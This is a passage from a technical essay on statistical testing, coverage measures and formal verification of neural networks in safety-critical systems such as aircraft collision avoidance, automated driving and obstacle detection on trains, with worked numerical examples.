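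The method can also compare two systems. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS Xa and TCAS side by side with the same seeds and rewarded near collisions that happened with only one of them. Searches of 2,700 encounters in each direction returned 28 paths on which only ACAS Xa failed and 39 on which only TCAS did. Engineers who retrain a network could use the same comparison to look for failures the old version didn't have.

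In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), Moss, Lee and colleagues found that adaptive stress testing uncovered more failures, and more likely ones, than the methods they compared it with. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review of the field, researchers have since extended the technique to driving systems and large language models. The review adds that stress testing gives no guarantee, because it doesn't cover every scenario.

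### Importance sampling

Suppose a system has one input, which follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and fails whenever the input is above 5. The most likely failure is an input of just over 5, but knowing this doesn't give the failure probability, which is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. With *N* plain random tests, the relative error of an estimate of *p* is typically

√((1 − *p*)/(*Np*))

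An error of 10 per cent therefore takes about 3.5 × 10⁸ tests.

Importance sampling draws the tests from a different distribution, in which failures are common, and then gives each failure a weight to undo the change. If *p*₀(*x*) is the real density of an input and *q*(*x*) is its density in the tests, the estimate is

(1/*N*) · Σ *p*₀(*xᵢ*)/*q*(*xᵢ*), summed over the tests that failed

In the example, engineers can move the centre of the distribution from 0 to 5, so that half the tests fail. The weight is then e^(12.5 − 5*x*). A failure at 5 counts as about 3.7 millionths of a failure, and a failure at 6 counts about 150 times less. With these weights, 570 tests are enough for a relative error of 10 per cent, about 600,000 times fewer than plain sampling needs.

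The estimate would be wrong if the system also failed below −4.8 and nobody knew it. The true failure probability would then be 1.08 × 10⁻⁶, but a test drawn around 5 has a chance of only about 6 × 10⁻²³ of landing below −4.8. The 570 tests would therefore still give an estimate of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, with a calculated error of 10 per cent, although the true figure is nearly four times as high. Running more tests around 5 would shrink the calculated error without correcting the estimate.

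The estimate is still unbiased, meaning that its average over endlessly many campaigns would be correct. About once in 3 × 10¹⁹ campaigns, a test would land below −4.8 and count as at least 7 × 10¹⁵ failures, which would make up for all the campaigns that missed the region. This doesn't help an engineer who runs only one campaign.

If the engineers knew about both regions, they could draw half the tests around 5 and half around −4.8, and about 690 tests would give a 10 per cent error. But discovering that the second region exists is difficult. In *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) warn that standard checks can fail to reveal such underestimates when the system's internal logic is unknown or too complicated to analyse.

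Their remedy is to estimate an upper bound on the failure probability. They use test results to train a classifier that marks out a region containing every failure and some safe inputs, then apply importance sampling to that region. The region is certain to contain every failure only if, whenever an input fails, any input that is at least as large in every coordinate fails too. The example with two regions breaks this condition, because −5 fails and 0 doesn't.

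### Learning where to sample

The ideal test distribution is the real one restricted to failures. Every test would then fail with a weight of exactly *p*, so a single test would give the right answer, but nobody can construct this distribution without already knowing *p*. The cross-entropy method approaches it in stages:

1. Draw a batch of inputs, at first from the real distribution, and run the tests.
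2. Select the tenth of the batch that came closest to failure. In the one-region example, these are the inputs above about 1.28.
3. Move the centre of the distribution to the average of the selected inputs, using weights to undo any earlier steering. The new centre is 1.75.
4. Repeat until at least a tenth of the batch fails, make a last adjustment using only the failures, and draw fresh tests for the final estimate.

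With large batches and a fixed spread, the centre of the bell curve moves from 0 to 1.75, 3.32, 4.80 and finally 5.19. The method works without advance knowledge of where the failures are, but a single bell curve can't centre on two separate regions.

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) used the cross-entropy method to test driving software on a simulated stretch of motorway in California with five other vehicles. Neural networks trained to imitate human drivers in recorded traffic controlled those vehicles. The method learned a distribution over small changes to these networks and over the vehicles' starting positions and speeds. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold. In runs sampled from the learned distribution, the other vehicles boxed the car in and those behind it drove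 20 per cent faster. This sampling produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain sampling.

The method saved fewer runs than this suggests. For a controller that drove using a laser scanner, it estimated the probability of the rarest event at 19.8 in a million, with a standard error of 8.9, from 100,000 runs drawn from the learned distribution. It had already used 500,000 runs to learn that distribution. Plain sampling with all 600,000 runs would have given a standard error of about 4.5. The method did better with a camera-based controller, for which it needed only 20,000 runs to learn a distribution.

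O'Kelly and colleagues estimated four probabilities for the camera-based controller, and all four were lower than the estimates from plain sampling. In one case, the estimate was 19 in 100,000, compared with 43 in 100,000 from plain sampling. That gap is about 2.5 standard errors, and the four results share the same runs, so chance may explain the pattern. A sampler that misses some failures would also produce the same pattern.

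### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting writes a rare probability as a product of larger ones. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) notes that it copes better with many inputs than the cross-entropy method, because it doesn't assume a particular shape for the distribution of failures. In the one-region example, it works as follows:

1. Draw *N* inputs from the real distribution, test them, and keep the tenth closest to failure, which are those above about 1.28.
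2. Copy these inputs until there are *N* again. Move each copy by a series of small random steps, and reject any step that would take it back below 1.28. A rule for accepting steps keeps the remaining inputs in their natural proportions.
3. Keep the top tenth again, which are now the inputs above 2.33. Further rounds raise the cut-off to 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75.
4. At this stage, 28.7 per cent of the inputs are above 5. The estimate is 0.1⁶ × 0.287, or 2.87 × 10⁻⁷.

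If the copies were fully independent, a relative error of 10 per cent would require about 5,650 inputs per round, or some 40,000 in all. Each random step requires another test, which multiplies this number. The method therefore needs far more tests than the 570 of importance sampling, but the engineers don't have to guess where the failures are. If the score is the distance to the nearer limit, each round keeps inputs on both sides of zero, and the method also finds the failures below −4.8.

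Webb, Rainforth and colleagues tested splitting in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018), using a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already determined that 172 of 500 properties of this network had counterexamples. Splitting found a counterexample for all 172, typically in about three seconds each. Plain random sampling, with ten billion tests per property, took about three minutes each and found no counterexample for eight of the 172. Splitting also ran on an image classifier with about two million weights and agreed with plain sampling where failures were common enough to compare the two.

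Splitting correctly gave a failure probability of zero for the other 328 properties, but a result of zero does not prove that failure is impossible. If no failure exists, the rounds could continue forever, so Webb and colleagues stop when the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum and report zero. The true probability may still be higher if the copies never reached an isolated fault. By contrast, ten billion plain tests without a failure give an upper bound on the failure probability of 4.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ at 99 per cent confidence. Webb and colleagues say their method may be unsuitable where an attacker chooses the inputs, because the attacker needs only one counterexample, however rare.

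The method is unbiased only if the copies mix perfectly and the scores vary continuously. The three-neuron network breaks the second condition because 94 per cent of its inputs have exactly the same score. The top tenth would include some of these inputs, so the cut-off would equal their score. Every input would meet that cut-off, and the search would never advance.

Norden and colleagues used splitting to test OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system, and estimated one failure per 1,250 miles of simulated motorway driving. They needed about a hundredth of the simulations that standard methods would have taken. OpenPilot's users had by then driven over 10 million miles. At the estimated rate, they would have had about 8,000 failures, but Norden and colleagues note a lack of publicly discussed incidents. Supervising drivers may have stepped in, or the simulated traffic may have been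 harsher than real traffic.

### Training the traffic to cause crashes

A crash in traffic can depend on hundreds of small decisions by several drivers. Changing all of them at once makes the importance weights very uneven, so the estimate becomes unreliable. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) therefore let the surrounding vehicles drive naturally almost all the time. A neural network selects the moments when one of them may make a dangerous move, such as cutting in, and sets the probability of that move. Importance weights then correct the estimate for these changed probabilities.

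This network is hard to train because most moments in traffic carry no information about crashes. Feng and colleagues removed the moments when no crash could happen soon and joined the rest together. In their motorway simulations, this left less than 1 per cent of the time steps and made training far less noisy.

On a simulated two-lane motorway, the trained traffic caused 3.2 crashes per thousand tests, about 20,000 times the natural rate. After weighting, the estimates matched those from 234 million tests in natural traffic. To narrow the 90 per cent confidence interval to within 30 per cent of the estimate, the method needed 91,000 tests on average, while testing in natural traffic needed 190 million.

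Feng and colleagues also tested a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on two test tracks while a simulator added virtual vehicles to what the car detected. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, whereas plain sampling would have needed more than 20 million. Nobody can run that many tests on a track, so these two estimates can't be checked against plain sampling.

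The error in the two-region calculation also occurred in Feng and colleagues' simulations. When they trained the traffic on data that it generated itself, the crash rate rose during training, which looked like progress, but the final estimate of the natural crash rate was too low. They solved this by collecting the training data with a fixed driving policy. In theory, the estimate is unbiased if every situation that can cause a crash has some chance of appearing in the tests, but the sampler centred on 5 meets this condition and still misses most of the failures.

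### Recent tests of driving software

The Michigan group has since built a fuller test around the same method. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) combines a "driver licensing test" of 14 set scenarios with a "driving intelligence test" in simulated city traffic. A newer version of Autoware passed 6 of the 14 scenarios. In one failure, a pedestrian crossed 14.7 metres ahead, and the car braked too late and too gently to avoid a collision that Liu and colleagues class as low-risk.

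In the traffic test, Autoware crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. Plain simulation could also measure a rate this high, since it would produce a hundred crashes in only about 33,000 miles. The traffic test was more useful for finding unexpected faults. When another vehicle slightly encroached on a roundabout, the software sometimes replanned its path and then stayed stuck there. The developers fixed this after Liu and colleagues reported it.

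Liu and colleagues also cite a finding that over 90 per cent of crashes involving automated vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Engineers who test only extreme situations could therefore miss the most common failures. Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver's test for automated vehicles* (2026) describes how researchers choose a small set of test cases from a large database of human driving to represent both everyday traffic and rare dangers. Such a database may contain few of the situations that arise only when a machine is driving.

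### Errors in the simulator

All these methods reduce the number of tests needed to estimate a failure probability in the simulator, but if the simulator is wrong, the estimate will be wrong too. Suppose the input in the one-region example has a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1. The failure probability is then 2.7 × 10⁻⁶, nearly ten times the estimate, although the calculated error is still 10 per cent. Estimates of rare-event probabilities are especially sensitive to such mistakes because they depend on the tails of the distribution, where engineers have the least data.

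Engineers can use real data to correct this kind of error. If new measurements show that the standard deviation is 1.1, they can recalculate the weights with the new density and reuse the same 570 tests. Recalculating the weights can't correct errors in how the simulated machine or the other drivers react, because those errors change which tests fail. Samari and colleagues note that the mismatch between a fitted model and the real system is still hard to quantify.

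Liu and colleagues checked their simulated human traffic against five years of crash records from Michigan. The simulation produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the records, and the types of crash were similar. This is good evidence that the simulated drivers crash into one another at a realistic rate, but weaker evidence about how people would react to an automated car that stops without warning in a roundabout, because the records describe human drivers.

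Results for Autoware at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, show how much an estimated crash rate can depend on the set-up. The number of natural-traffic tests that Feng and colleagues calculated for the track implies about 1.4 crashes per million tests. Liu and colleagues give a figure of 3,010 crashes per million miles for a simulation of the same site. The two rates would agree only if each of the earlier tests covered less than a metre. The studies used different versions of Autoware and different traffic simulations, so both estimates may be correct, but neither can be applied to the other set-up.

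An inaccurate simulator matters less in a search for failures, because engineers can check each failure the search finds. Lee and colleagues judged that some of the near collisions they found, in which a pilot suddenly climbed or dived towards another aircraft, were even rarer than the model implied, because the simulator left out the early warnings that make pilots aware of nearby traffic. O'Kelly and colleagues argue that their method can find dangerous scenarios even when its model of traffic is inaccurate, although the probabilities are then unreliable.

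To guarantee a bound on real failures, engineers would also have to bound how often the simulator passes a situation in which the real system would fail. To show with 99 per cent confidence that such mismatches add no more than 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ to the failure probability, they would need about 16 million random real-world tests without a mismatch. The zero-failure rule would require the same number of tests to show that limit directly on the real system, without a simulator.

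## Do coverage measures show that a network has been tested thoroughly?

When engineers search for failures and find none, they can't tell whether the network is safe or they searched in the wrong places. They would like a score that shows how much they have tested and when they can stop. For ordinary software, they can use the share of the code that the tests have run. This doesn't work for neural networks. In most of the systems tested in *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), a single randomly picked input ran all of the code.

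A coverage measure scores how much of a network, an input space or a set of scenarios a test set has exercised. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, argue that adding a test must never lower the score, that the order of the tests must not affect it, and that it must have a known maximum so that testers know when to stop.

### Neuron coverage

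Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage, which is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates. A neuron counts as activated if its output is above a threshold that the tester chooses. To see how this works, add a fourth neuron to the three-neuron network:

*y* = max(0, *x* − 4.2) − 2 · max(0, *x* − 4.5) + max(0, *x* − 4.8) + 0.05 · max(0, 1 − *x*)

The new neuron is active only for readings below 1, and adds at most 0.05 to the steering correction. With a threshold of zero, three tests give these results:

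| Test | Active neurons | Output | Neuron coverage so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* = 0 | fourth | 0.05 | 25% |
| *x* = 3 | none | 0 | 25% |
| *x* = 10 | first, second and third | 0 | 100% |

All three outputs are within the limit of 0.1 and coverage is complete, but the tests missed the fault between 4.3 and 4.7. It occurs only when the first neuron is active and the third is not, and no test produced that combination.

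The calculation uses neither the specification nor the operating distribution. Coverage would still be 100 per cent if the limit were 0.4, which the network meets everywhere, and it would not depend on how often the machine received readings near 4.5. This score alone therefore cannot establish a bound on the failure probability.

DeepXplore, a tool built by Pei and colleagues, uses neuron coverage to generate tests. It takes several networks trained for the same task and alters an input to make one network disagree with the others while activating more neurons. It chooses each change using the slope of the outputs, as a gradient attack does. If the networks disagree, at least one is probably wrong, so nobody has to label the input by hand. In one case, a steering network correctly turned left at a bend but turned right, into the guardrail, when the same image was slightly darker. The tool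 found thousands of errors in 15 networks, and its inputs reached 34 per cent higher neuron coverage than the same number of random ones. These results don't show whether activating more neurons or seeking disagreement exposed the errors.

### Finer measures

Researchers soon proposed stricter measures. *K*-multisection coverage divides each neuron's range of outputs in training into *k* equal sections and counts how many the tests reach. Boundary coverage counts outputs beyond that range. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that calculates six such measures and its use on TaxiNet, the runway-steering network.

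Suppose the original three-neuron network was trained on readings from 0 to 10 and *k* is 10. Twelve tests, at 0 and at every half unit from 5 to 10, reach all ten sections of all three neurons. Every output is zero, so the tests miss the fault. With 24 sections, one section of the first neuron's range lies entirely inside the fault, so full coverage would expose it. This works because the network has a single input, and each section corresponds to a short stretch of readings. In a network with many inputs, a section can correspond to a large region of the input space, and one test anywhere in that region covers the section.

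Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, adapted MC/DC, the aviation criterion under which tests must show that each condition can by itself change a decision. They treat a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. Two tests achieve sign-sign coverage of a pair of neurons if

- the earlier neuron switches between active and inactive;
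- no other neuron in its layer switches;
- the later neuron also switches.

An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons but 12,500 pairs of neurons in neighbouring hidden layers, so a criterion that requires testing every pair is much harder to satisfy than neuron coverage.

The analogy with MC/DC is imperfect because a neuron can change its output without switching. Sun and colleagues give an example in which the first neuron in a layer switches off between two tests and a neuron in the next layer goes from 0.8 to −14. These two neurons count as a covered pair, but the second neuron in the earlier layer also rose from 0 to 2, and its weight of −7 accounts for the whole −14. That rise doesn't count as a switch under their definition. If only the first neuron had changed, the later one would have ended at 0 and would not have switched. Sun and colleagues define three further criteria that take the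 size of changes into account.

Surprise adequacy, which Jinhan Kim, Robert Feldt and Shin Yoo proposed in 2019, measures how much the neurons' outputs for a new input differ from their outputs for the training inputs. The underlying idea, according to *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), is that a good test set should be surprising compared with the training set. Surprise coverage divides this measure into intervals, up to a chosen maximum, and counts the intervals that the tests reach. Full coverage can still miss whole types of input. For a driving network, thick fog and a fallen tree might fall in the same interval, and a test of either one would then cover it.

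A more demanding measure would count patterns of active and inactive neurons. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) point out that *n* neurons have 2ⁿ possible patterns, while one pattern with every neuron active is enough for full neuron coverage. Only four patterns can occur in the three-neuron network, and tests at 0, 4.25, 4.75 and 10 reach all of them. The outputs are 0, 0.05, 0.05 and 0, so these tests miss the fault even with full pattern coverage.

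Testing the corners of each pattern's region would find it. The output of a ReLU network is linear within each region, so its highest value there is at a corner. For this network, tests at 0, 4.2, 4.5, 4.8 and 10 are enough to prove that the highest output is 0.3. This gives a guarantee for every input, but most networks have too many patterns for the method to be practical.

### Does higher coverage find more faults?

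Early support for these measures came mostly from adversarial examples. Adding adversarial images to a test set tended to raise its coverage, and researchers took this as a sign that high coverage is associated with finding faults.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, offered a different explanation. Fine-grained measures divide the space of neuron outputs into many small parts. Adversarial examples occur throughout these parts, while the available natural images are very sparse, so a search for errors will find them whether or not it tracks coverage. In their experiments with natural images, test sets with higher coverage did not contain more misclassified images. They call this work preliminary, but later studies support it. Aghababaeyan and colleagues (2023), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test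 Case Diversity*, cite several that found a positive correlation between coverage and adversarial inputs but no significant correlation with natural inputs. They also warn against counting every misclassified image as a separate fault, because many have the same cause, so they group similar errors.

Harel-Canada and colleagues ran a much larger experiment on six networks that classify images and two that steer a car. They modified two standard gradient attacks to also spread activity more evenly across the neurons, which raises neuron coverage, and varied the weight given to this second goal. This produced 2,095 test sets of 100 images each. For every network, attack and activation threshold, they calculated the correlation between a test set's neuron coverage and the share of its images that fooled the network. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise together perfectly, and −1 means that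 one falls as the other rises.

Only two of the 64 combinations had a strong positive correlation (0.7 or more), and both came from the same network and attack. The correlation was negative in 33 combinations, but strongly so in only one. Most of the correlations were weak. On average, 65 per cent of attacks succeeded when they were not designed to raise coverage, and 35 per cent when they were designed to raise it most strongly.

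Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that raising coverage makes it harder to generate an effective test set. The drop in successful attacks supports this, but adding any second goal to an attack will usually make it worse at the first. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against using neuron coverage to generate tests than against using it to judge an existing test set.

Harel-Canada and colleagues also found that raising coverage often made the images less natural and could make the network's answers less varied. In one test, they started with 30 images of each handwritten digit, all of which the network classified correctly, and altered them to raise coverage by about 40 per cent. The network then classified 45 per cent of the altered images as an 8, because images of an 8 tend to activate more neurons than those of other digits. They also found that DeepXplore and a similar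 tool, DeepTest, had turned many driving scenes completely white but kept the original steering angle as the correct answer.

Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner isolated the effect of neuron coverage in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022). They altered photographs of crowds and collected those on which a person-detecting network did much worse than on the originals. In some runs, they kept an altered photograph only if it also raised neuron coverage. Retraining on the collected images made the network more robust, but they found no evidence that the coverage requirement helped. They also describe a 2019 study of 100 image classifiers by Dong and colleagues. In that study, neither high test coverage nor a rise in coverage after retraining necessarily meant that a network was more robust.

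### Replies and newer evidence

Coverage can still lead testers to different errors from those that gradient attacks find. In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) found coverage-guided searches less effective than gradient attacks. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) repeated and extended the comparison in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*. They confirmed the result, but also found that retraining a network on images from gradient attacks did not repair the defects that coverage-guided searches had found. Engineers who use only gradient attacks may therefore leave some defects in place.

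Another reply is that neuron coverage treats all neurons as equally important. *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020) measures coverage only over the neurons that matter most to the network's decisions. It reports that this helps assess how varied the inputs in a test set are in meaning, though its evaluation also relied on adversarial examples.

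Kim and colleagues reasonably argue that coverage is different from the ability to find faults, since a single test that exposes a fault has low coverage and a broad set of tests can have high coverage even if they all pass. Harel-Canada and colleagues note that code coverage in ordinary software may not correlate with finding defects either. But code coverage also helps aviation engineers find code that serves no requirement. Neuron coverage can't do this, because engineers can't trace single neurons to requirements.

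Kim and colleagues studied Neural Coverage, a 2023 measure based on the spread of the neurons' outputs and the correlations between them. Adding tests can reduce the spread. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100, but adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. The measure's designers avoided this by ignoring any test that would lower the score, which made the score depend on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled one set of images 20 times, the lowest score was 10.4 per cent below the highest. The measure also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

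Kim and colleagues recommend judging coverage measures by how well they reflect a test set's ability to detect many kinds of fault, including mistakes that developers make in building and training networks. They also checked an assumption that Neural Coverage's designers made when evaluating it. The designers assumed that slightly altered images are a weaker test than the standard ones if the network still classifies them the same way. Kim and colleagues made 101 deliberately faulty versions of an image classifier. The standard test images exposed 44 of them, and the altered images exposed 46. The difference is too small to show that the altered images were better, but they clearly had some value as tests.

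The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes the empirical evidence on coverage as generally discouraging. Coverage measures may help testers find varied inputs, but no experiment has established a score at which testing can safely stop.

### Combinations of conditions

Engineers can also measure coverage over a network's inputs. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that measures based on a network's structure take a lot of work to use when developers retrain it often. A measure based only on inputs doesn't depend on the network, so a test set keeps the same score after retraining, but the score can't distinguish a good network from a bad one.

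Combinatorial coverage starts from a list of factors, such as weather, road type and speed, each with a few possible values. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define *t*-way coverage as the share of all valid combinations of *t* values that appear in the data. With ten factors of five values each, the numbers are:

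| Combinations | Number | Number in each test |
|---|---|---|
| Two factors at a time | 45 × 5² = 1,125 | 45 |
| Three factors at a time | 120 × 5³ = 15,000 | 120 |
| All ten factors | 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 | 1 |

Covering every pair takes at least 25 tests, and about 50 are enough if engineers choose them well. Those 50 tests cover at most 6,000 of the 15,000 three-way combinations. A network that fails only when rain, darkness and a bend occur together may therefore pass a test set with complete two-way coverage.

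Tests can also miss a fault inside a range that counts as covered. Suppose engineers divide the three-neuron network's readings into five ranges and test the middle of each, at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. Coverage is complete and every output is zero, but the network fails in a fifth of the range from 4 to 6.

Full *t*-way coverage would prove that no input fails if two assumptions held: that every failure depends on at most *t* factors, and that inputs with the same factor values all pass or all fail. The first has some support in ordinary software, for which Cody and colleagues cite evidence that interactions among a few components cause nearly all failures. Neither assumption is safe for a network that combines thousands of pixels.

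Even the second assumption would give only a weak bound on the failure probability. Each passing test would rule out failure for one of the 9,765,625 full combinations. If all combinations were equally common in service, 50 passes would show only that the failure probability is below 99.9995 per cent. If 50 random tests all passed, the zero-failure rule would give a bound of about 9 per cent at 99 per cent confidence, without the second assumption.

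Cody and colleagues say their experiment refutes the claim that coverage is unrelated to errors on natural inputs. They trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how dark the image is, and its region on a map that another network had learned. They counted an image as uncovered if it had a pair of factor values that never appeared together in an upright image. For digits rotated by 30 degrees, the network classified 76 per cent of covered images correctly and 51 per cent of uncovered ones. At 45 degrees, the figures were 49 and 18 per cent.

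This measure helps pick out difficult images, but the result doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, who criticised measures of activity inside the network. The result also shows that covered inputs aren't necessarily safe, since the network got more than half of the covered images wrong at 45 degrees.

### Driving and flight scenarios

Scenario coverage is the share of listed situations that the tests include. For a collision-avoidance system, the list might contain head-on, crossing and overtaking encounters, each with the other aircraft climbing, level or descending. Nine tests would cover the list. But one of the near collisions that stress testing found in ACAS Xa happened because the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting to an advisory. A test of the same type of encounter with a faster reaction might have passed.

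The list can also be incomplete, and a score of 100 per cent on it gives no information about the situations it leaves out. Testers ran Autoware in simulated city traffic and discovered that it could get stuck at a roundabout, a problem they did not find through the 14 set scenarios.

Engineers can use a list of scenarios to bound the probability of failure if they know how often each scenario occurs and run enough random tests within each one. They multiply each scenario's bound by its share of real use, add up the results, and then add the share of real use that the list leaves out. If the list covers 99 per cent of driving and tests show that the failure probability in every scenario is below 1 in 10,000, the overall bound is about 1 in 100, almost all of it from the missing 1 per cent. This bound comes from the random tests and the known frequencies, not from the coverage score.

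### Learned descriptions of images

Images have too many pixels for engineers to count combinations of pixel values. They can instead use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then rebuilds an approximation of the image from them. Engineers can divide the space of these numbers, called the latent space, into regions and count how many the tests reach. Cody and colleagues used an autoencoder to make the map in their experiment, reducing the numbers to two and dividing the resulting square into 25 regions. Without the map, they found no correlation between coverage and error as the digits rotated.

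Input Domain Coverage applies combinatorial coverage to such a latent space. According to Kim and colleagues, its scores correlate strongly with fault detection, which makes it more promising than neuron coverage. But even a full score doesn't cover details that the compression discards. For example, an autoencoder that reproduces the general shape of a street may lose a distant pedestrian, so images with and without the pedestrian fall in the same region.

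The score can also reach its maximum after very few tests. Kim and colleagues applied a related method to a standard set of 10,000 test images. It grouped the images into 40 clusters in a latent space, so 40 images were enough to cover them all. As with neuron coverage, no theorem links a full score to a failure probability.

### Estimating the remaining error

In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), Peleska, Brüning and colleagues combine coverage with statistical testing. Their example is a driverless freight train that uses cameras and neural networks to detect obstacles on the track. They analyse the trained network mathematically to divide all possible images into equivalence classes according to how its layers process them. They then use statistical tests to estimate the residual probability that the trained network makes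 a safety-critical error, with an upper confidence limit.

The limit bounds a failure probability, but engineers could also get such a bound from the zero-failure rule without any classes. Peleska and colleagues argue that the classes are essential for showing that the tests have covered the network's neurons and the connections between its layers. The classes could reveal gaps that can't be seen from the number of tests passed. If one class accounts for one image in a million, there is a 90 per cent chance that 100,000 random images will include none from it. Engineers who know the class exists can look for such images and test them separately.

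Covering every class would not by itself prove that the network handles every image correctly, because the classes depend on how the network processes images and not on what is on the track. If the network processes a person in grey clothing in the same way as an empty track, both images may belong to one class, and a correct answer for the empty track would not show that the network can detect the person. The statistical limit also assumes that the test images represent those the network will receive in operation.

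Peleska and colleagues then calculate the risk for a complete detection system with three subsystems, each with two channels. The system accepts a result only if all three subsystems agree, and otherwise switches to a safe state. They conclude that it could have fewer than 10⁻⁷ hazardous failures per hour on freight trains travelling at up to 120 kilometres an hour, even if it used only cameras. They set this speed limit because they found no reliable published failure probabilities for camera-based detection on faster trains.

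As with redundant versions of a program, the calculation holds only if the channels fail independently, and they may not, because fog could obscure every camera's view at once.

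## What can formal verification prove about a network?

A test set leaves the inputs between its tests unchecked, however high its coverage. Formal verification uses the network's weights to prove that no input in a set produces a forbidden output. The set is usually a box, in which each input variable may take any value between its lower and upper limits.

### Intervals and linear bounds

A network with two inputs and two neurons is enough to show how the main methods work:

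*y* = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂) + max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

A is the first neuron and B is the second. Both inputs range from −1 to 1, and the property to prove is that *y* never exceeds 2.5. The highest output is 2, so the property is true, but not every method can prove it.

**Interval bound propagation** passes the input limits through the network one operation at a time. The sum entering A lies between −2 and 2, and so does the difference entering B. Each neuron therefore outputs between 0 and 2, and *y* lies between 0 and 4. This bound is valid but too loose to prove the property. A outputs 2 only when *x*₂ is 1, and B only when *x*₂ is −1, so they can never both output 2. The method misses this because it bounds each neuron separately, ignoring the input they share.

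**Linear bound propagation** keeps that record by bounding each neuron with a linear function of the inputs instead of a fixed number. Suppose the value *z* entering a ReLU ranges from a negative number *l* to a positive number *u*. The ReLU's graph bends upwards at zero, so the straight line that joins its two ends lies above it:

max(0, *z*) ≤ *u*(*z* − *l*) / (*u* − *l*)

For A and B, *l* is −2 and *u* is 2, so the line is *z*/2 + 1. Adding the two lines gives

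*y* ≤ (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2 + 1 + (*x*₁ − *x*₂)/2 + 1 = *x*₁ + 2

The two *x*₂ terms cancel, and the bound falls from 4 to 3. This is still not enough.

In a deeper network, the verifier works back from the output, replacing each layer with its linear bounds until only the inputs are left. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the last step for α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 and 2026 competitions. To find the lowest value of a linear function over a box, the verifier sets each input with a positive coefficient to its lower limit and those with a negative coefficient to their upper limits. This takes one multiplication per input, however large the box is.

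The verifier can use any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 as a lower bound on a ReLU, because all such lines lie on or below the graph. Suppose the property were that *y* is never below −0.5. With slope 0 for both neurons, the bound is *y* ≥ 0, which proves it. With slope 1, the bound is *y* ≥ 2*x*₁, which can be as low as −2, too low to prove the property. The α in α,β-CROWN stands for these slopes, which the verifier adjusts step by step to tighten the final bound. A poor choice of slopes can make the bound looser but not false.

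The bound of 3 is loose because it treats A and B separately. Treating them together gives the bound *y* ≤ *x*₁ + 1, which holds everywhere in the box and yields the exact maximum of 2 without further work. Some verifiers look for such joint bounds on groups of neurons. Others carry forward a geometric description of all the values a layer can take. In this example, the pairs of values entering A and B fill a diamond with corners 2 units from the centre, so the two values can't both be 2. Describing these shapes takes more computation as the number of neurons grows, and most verifiers use them selectively.

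### Branch and bound

If the bounds are inconclusive, the verifier can use branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. The verifier discards every case in which the bound proves the property and splits the others again.

One way is to split the input box. Cutting the range of *x*₁ into three pieces proves the property with the same linear bounds as before:

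| Range of *x*₁ | Range of the values entering A and B | Linear bound on *y* | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | −2 to 1 | (2*x*₁ + 4)/3 | 1.33 |
| 0 to 0.5 | −1 to 1.5 | 1.2*x*₁ + 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 to 1 | −0.5 to 2 | 1.6*x*₁ + 0.8 | 2.4 |

In a smaller box, the line above each ReLU lies closer to its graph, so the bounds improve with every split. Splitting works well for a handful of inputs, but when the inputs are thousands of pixels, halving one pixel's range hardly improves the bounds.

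The other way is to split on whether a neuron is active:

- If A is inactive, *y* is just B's output, which is at most 2.
- If A and B are both active, *y* = 2*x*₁, which is at most 2.
- If A is active and B is inactive, *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂, which is at most 2.

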